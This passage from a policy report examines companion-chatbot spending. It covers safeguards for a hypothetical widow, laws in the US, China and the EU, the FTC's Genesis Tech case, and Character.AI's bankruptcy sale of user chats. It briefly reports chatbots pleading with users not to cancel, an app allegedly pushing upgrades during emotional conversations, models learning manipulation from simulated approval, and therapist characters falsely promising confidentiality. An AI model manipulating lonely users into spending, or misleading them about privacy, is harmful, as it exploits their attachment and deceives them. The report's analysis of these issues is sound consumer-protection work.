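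The company could also let users download their conversations and their companion's description. Helen could then recreate her companion elsewhere, so no company could charge her whatever it liked for access to the companion. But this might also prolong an attachment she can't afford. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger. If Helen is already in debt, she will need debt advice and perhaps bereavement counselling. The company should offer both without making her close her account first.

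### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Who could best apply it | What it would do for Helen | Best evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selling through the companion | App maker | Remove offers from her chats | No test of spending | Selling moves to notifications |
| Totals in pounds | App maker or app store | Show £365 before her eleventh pack | Short-term gambling studies | She thinks it is worth the money |
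| Limit set in advance | App store or card issuer | Refuse her second pack | Mixed results in gambling | She raises it after a week |
| Delay | App maker or app store | Hold her third pack in the second month | Little, and mixed | The company advertises during the wait |
| Questions from a person | Independent service | Ask what she meant to spend | Norwegian phone trial | The company has little reason to pay for it |
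| Trusted contact | App maker or app store | Alert her sister when she passes £100 | No test of spending | The contact is dead or controlling |
| Easy exit | App maker or app store | Let her cancel without pleading | Farewell experiments, which measured engagement | She comes back with no limit |
| Support after a loss or shutdown | App maker, then app store | Refund her coins and refer her to debt advice | None for companion users | The company has closed |

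## What does the law require of companion companies, and who bears the loss?

Laws written for companion chatbots mostly deal with suicide, children and whether users know they are talking to software. Few mention money, so adults who overspend on a companion have to rely on general consumer law. That law handles hidden charges much better than prices the user knew about. The user usually bears the loss. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed that users may also have little say over who gets their conversations.

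### What the companion laws require about money

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and they must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that provision, the closest the bill came to a rule about money.

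Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But none of the law's duties concerns spending. A Californian like Helen, the imaginary widow whose monthly bill rose to £400, could sue only if the company had broken one of those duties.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. An early bill also required a procedure for "financial harm to others", but the final law left this out. That procedure would have done little for Helen, because it concerned users who talked about harming someone else financially.

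Other states have since followed. According to JCOTS, 16 had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and ten of the new laws had provisions for minors. One reason is a White House executive order that discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

The clearest rule about spending is in Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It bans companion chatbots from asking minors for gifts or in-app purchases as if the relationship depended on them. Adults get no such protection, although the same sales pitch could work on those who are lonely.

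China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, also protect adults by banning emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. The draft published in December 2025 dealt with money more directly. It required companies to let guardians block children's purchases, and to encourage users to seek help if a conversation revealed a serious threat to their property. The second requirement could have covered someone like Dennis Biesma, whose largest costs were outside the chatbot, but companies would have had to monitor conversations to comply.

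The EU's Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Commission planned to propose it in the last quarter of 2026, after a consultation that covered dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on the text, so it probably won't bind companies before 2028. European consumer authorities have published principles on how existing law applies to video game currencies. Under these principles, companies should show prices in real money and avoid making people buy more currency than they need. The same reasoning should apply to a companion app that sells a gift for 500 coins but doesn't sell a pack of 500 coins.

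| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires about users' spending |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Nothing specific |
| New York companion law | In force | Nothing specific |
| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | No asking minors to spend to keep the relationship |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | No emotional manipulation into unreasonable decisions |
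| EU AI Act | Bans in force | No manipulation that causes significant harm, including financial harm |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | Nothing yet |

### Could unintended harm break the EU's ban on manipulation?

The EU AI Act contains two bans that could apply to companion chatbots. Both took effect in February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To use the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show four things:

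1. The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique had "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" means the regulator doesn't have to prove the company wanted anyone to overspend. The Act's introductory notes confirm that intent to cause harm isn't required, and they count damage to financial interests as harm.

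The word "purposefully" is a bigger obstacle, because a chatbot can learn to plead with users without anyone intending it. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, suggest that a system can still count as manipulative if it learned the technique from its training data or by exploiting human feedback. Williams and colleagues saw models learn manipulative behaviour when they trained them on simulated users' approval.

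The Act doesn't say how much money counts as significant harm. The guidelines take into account how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. Helen spent £710 in three months, an amount one widow could easily afford but that might leave another unable to pay her rent. Biesma's debts would be much more likely to qualify, but a regulator might struggle to show that manipulation rather than mania caused them.

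The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies to unintended effects and requires significant harm, but the regulator doesn't have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique. Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't generally qualify, because anyone can experience it. Someone already deep in debt might be covered, but a lonely person with savings probably wouldn't be, unless their age or a disability made them vulnerable.

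A company could therefore break the ban on manipulation by causing financial harm it didn't intend, but probably only in severe cases where the regulator could link the loss to something the chatbot did. No regulator appears to have fined a companion company under either ban.

European consumer law may be easier to use because it doesn't require significant harm. It bans aggressive sales practices that are likely to make the average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't. Courts can consider whether the seller exploited a misfortune it knew about and that was serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. Helen told her companion that her husband had died, but it is unclear whether the company knows this if no employee has read the message. The company would find it harder to deny knowing if it used her messages to decide when to show her an offer. Britain has similar rules, and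 since April 2025 its competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking them.

### Hidden charges and the Genesis Tech case

US consumer law also works best when a company has hidden the cost. In June 2026, the FTC sued Genesis Tech, a network of companies that sells subscriptions to products such as fitness apps and PDF editors. Its most relevant product is Nebula, which offers horoscopes and online chats with psychics. Like some companion apps, Nebula sells credits for conversations.

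The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Nebula used small print to sign customers up for a subscription. A customer takes a quiz, uploads a photo of their palm and chooses a price for a personalised reading, such as $5. The payment form reads, "You will be charged only $5", but under the small print on the previous page, they will also pay $45 every 30 days after a week's trial. Someone who didn't notice would pay $545 in the first year. Nebula then encourages customers to buy credits for more quizzes and psychic chats.

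Many customers who tried to cancel found no working way to do so, and Nebula often kept charging people after confirming their cancellation. It took more than $37.4m from US customers through PayPal between January 2023 and June 2025.

The FTC argues that customers lost money on charges they hadn't knowingly agreed to. It relies on the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent before charging them and provide a simple way to cancel. A federal court struck down a separate FTC rule on subscriptions in 2025, but the agency has continued to enforce ROSCA, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Free Trial. Auto Renewal. Federal Lawsuit*.

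A court temporarily halted the business at the FTC's request but has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) cites a law firm's view that the FTC no longer checks only whether the required disclosures exist. This view fits the allegation that Nebula disclosed its subscription in small print that the payment form contradicted.

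Companion apps could face similar claims, since Rauh and colleagues found unclear cancellation instructions and limits hidden in small print in their audit. But the tactics the FTC lists in the Genesis Tech case all concern hidden terms, unauthorised charges and cancellation. The agency doesn't allege that customers became dependent on their psychics. A companion app with clear prices and a working cancel button could take a lot of money from an attached user without using any of these tactics.

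### When the user knew the price

The FTC could still argue that such an app's practices were unfair, even if the company didn't lie or intend harm. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

Helen's case would be hard to win under this test. Her loss might be substantial, especially if thousands of other users had similar ones. But the company would point out that she saw a price every time she bought a pack and could have stopped, and that the companion comforted her after her husband's death. The FTC would have a stronger case if the chatbot had begged her not to cancel, because the company would have made the loss harder to avoid with no obvious benefit to her.

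Winning might not get her money back quickly either. In 2021, the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of getting refunds under the FTC Act. ROSCA gives the agency another route, but only for problems such as hidden terms and difficult cancellation. For other unfair practices, the FTC usually has to go through a longer process to get them.

In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint with the FTC accusing the companion app Replika of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. They alleged that it prompted users to upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and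 Replika's developer was not among the seven. By December 2026, the FTC appeared to have published no findings from the inquiry and taken no public action on the complaint.

### What a reminder that the companion is AI can do

Telling people that a chatbot is AI protects anyone who thinks it is human. It might have helped Edimar Rocha Martins, who crossed Brazil to find a woman who didn't exist, although he saw her in social media videos, not in a companion app. But most companion apps advertise that their characters are AI, so few users are likely to need telling. Users who know can still become attached. Mickey Small, for example, never mistook ChatGPT for a person but still believed what it told her.

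New York requires a reminder at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. If the rule had covered Biesma, he would have seen about two reminders on a night when he talked to Eva for five hours. He might soon have stopped noticing them, as people do with repeated security warnings.

The reminders also leave out what the user is spending. A companion app could meet New York's requirements and never show Helen that she had spent £710 in three months. A law could instead require apps to show users that total, which she might not know.

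### What happened when Character.AI ran out of money?

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell its business under court supervision. It was losing $8m to $9m a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that subscriptions would stay active and billing would not change for the time being. Users could still export their data or delete their accounts. The company would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer to keep it running.

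People who had paid for a year in advance would have become creditors in a shutdown. US bankruptcy law gives consumers priority over ordinary creditors for up to $3,800 paid for services they never received. That would cover almost any companion subscription, but lenders with a claim on the company's assets are usually paid first, so there might be nothing left for subscribers.

A bankruptcy sale keeps the service running, but it can make old complaints harder to pursue. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The new owner would not take on the company's debt to a user who believed they had been overcharged, so that user would generally have to seek the money from the bankrupt company.

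#### Who gets the chats?

The main dispute was over the users' conversations. In *What the therapist bot heard* (2026), Rijo reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge in a letter that the chats could reveal people's medical conditions, sexual orientation and financial worries. The federation enclosed a report in which the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI all told the researcher testing them that the conversation was confidential.

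Companion chats could replace weeks of grooming for a fraudster, because many users have already volunteered the details that romance baiting manuals tell fraudsters to collect. There is no sign that criminals have obtained Character.AI's chats, but a leak or careless resale could expose the company's users to romance fraud.

The company told users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." It argued that the policy still allowed it to transfer data along with its assets, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but didn't require it.

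The same 40 attorneys general had already set nine conditions for anyone buying the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of those conditions in the draft contract the company filed in November.

The company then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, to make the opening bid for the platform. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the plan (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The platform held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data.

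*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge let the bid go ahead after the company agreed to reveal who was behind it, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with an offer worth more than $32m, including $24.7m in cash. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's technology for $20m.

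Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the results. The company denies selling data to a data buyer, and says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

| What the attorneys general wanted | Position on 5 December 2026 |
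|---|---|
| Leave out children's chats | The company says no under-18 accounts or their data will transfer |
| Leave out other sensitive data | Adults' chat histories transfer with the platform |
| Hold the buyer to the existing privacy promises | The buyer says it will maintain privacy standards, and the judge could still impose conditions |
| Reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder | The judge allowed its bid, and it won |

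The attorneys general seem to have won their most important demand, although it may not help children who registered as adults. Adults can keep their chats from the new owner by deleting their accounts before the sale closes, which the company expects to happen around 31 December. Someone attached to a character would have to give up that relationship to protect their privacy.

The new owner will also probably have to cut costs or earn more from each user, because the cash it is paying would cover only about three months of Character.AI's recent losses. It will have the chat histories, which could show which users are most attached.

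### Who should pay for the loss?

In Britain, banks have to refund many romance fraud victims, but that rule wouldn't help Helen. She paid by card, nobody defrauded her, and she received what she bought. Four parties could bear a loss like hers.

| Who pays | Argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user | She knew the price and received the companionship | The company has little reason to change a harmful design |
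| The company | It sets the prices, can see the chats and payments, and keeps most of the money | It may be bankrupt or based abroad |
| The app store | It can see spending across apps and takes a share | It can't see the chats or payments made on websites |
| The card issuer | It can reverse a payment | It sees little of what the user bought, and other customers may bear the cost |

A rule requiring companies to refund every purchase a user regrets would be too broad. People could enjoy months of conversation and then ask for their money back. This moral hazard is more serious here than in romance fraud, where victims don't know there will be anything to refund. It would also be very hard to establish whether attachment had caused a particular purchase.

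A better rule would make companies refund money they took by breaking a clear requirement, such as by ignoring a spending limit or charging someone after they had cancelled. Nobody would have to decide how attached the customer was or whether the companion had manipulated them. Suppose Helen had set a limit of £50 a month and the app let her exceed it. She would get back the £560 she spent above the limit over three months. If the app store had taken a 30% commission, it could return £168 and the company £392.

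The store could also pay the company's share if the company failed, and then claim the money in the bankruptcy. To cover that risk, it could hold back a small part of each payment to companion apps, as payment processors already do with risky merchants. A processor could do the same for purchases on websites. This would raise costs for honest companies too, so it would make most sense for prepaid subscriptions and unspent coins, where the user has clearly paid for something they haven't yet received.

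None of this would help people like Biesma or Tom Millar, because most of their money went to other businesses. To recover it from OpenAI, they would have to show that the company was responsible for the loss. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software but exclude purely financial losses. Someone could claim for lost earnings if a defective chatbot had caused a medically recognised psychological injury that stopped them working. But they would have to prove the chatbot caused the injury, which would be difficult in a case like Biesma's.
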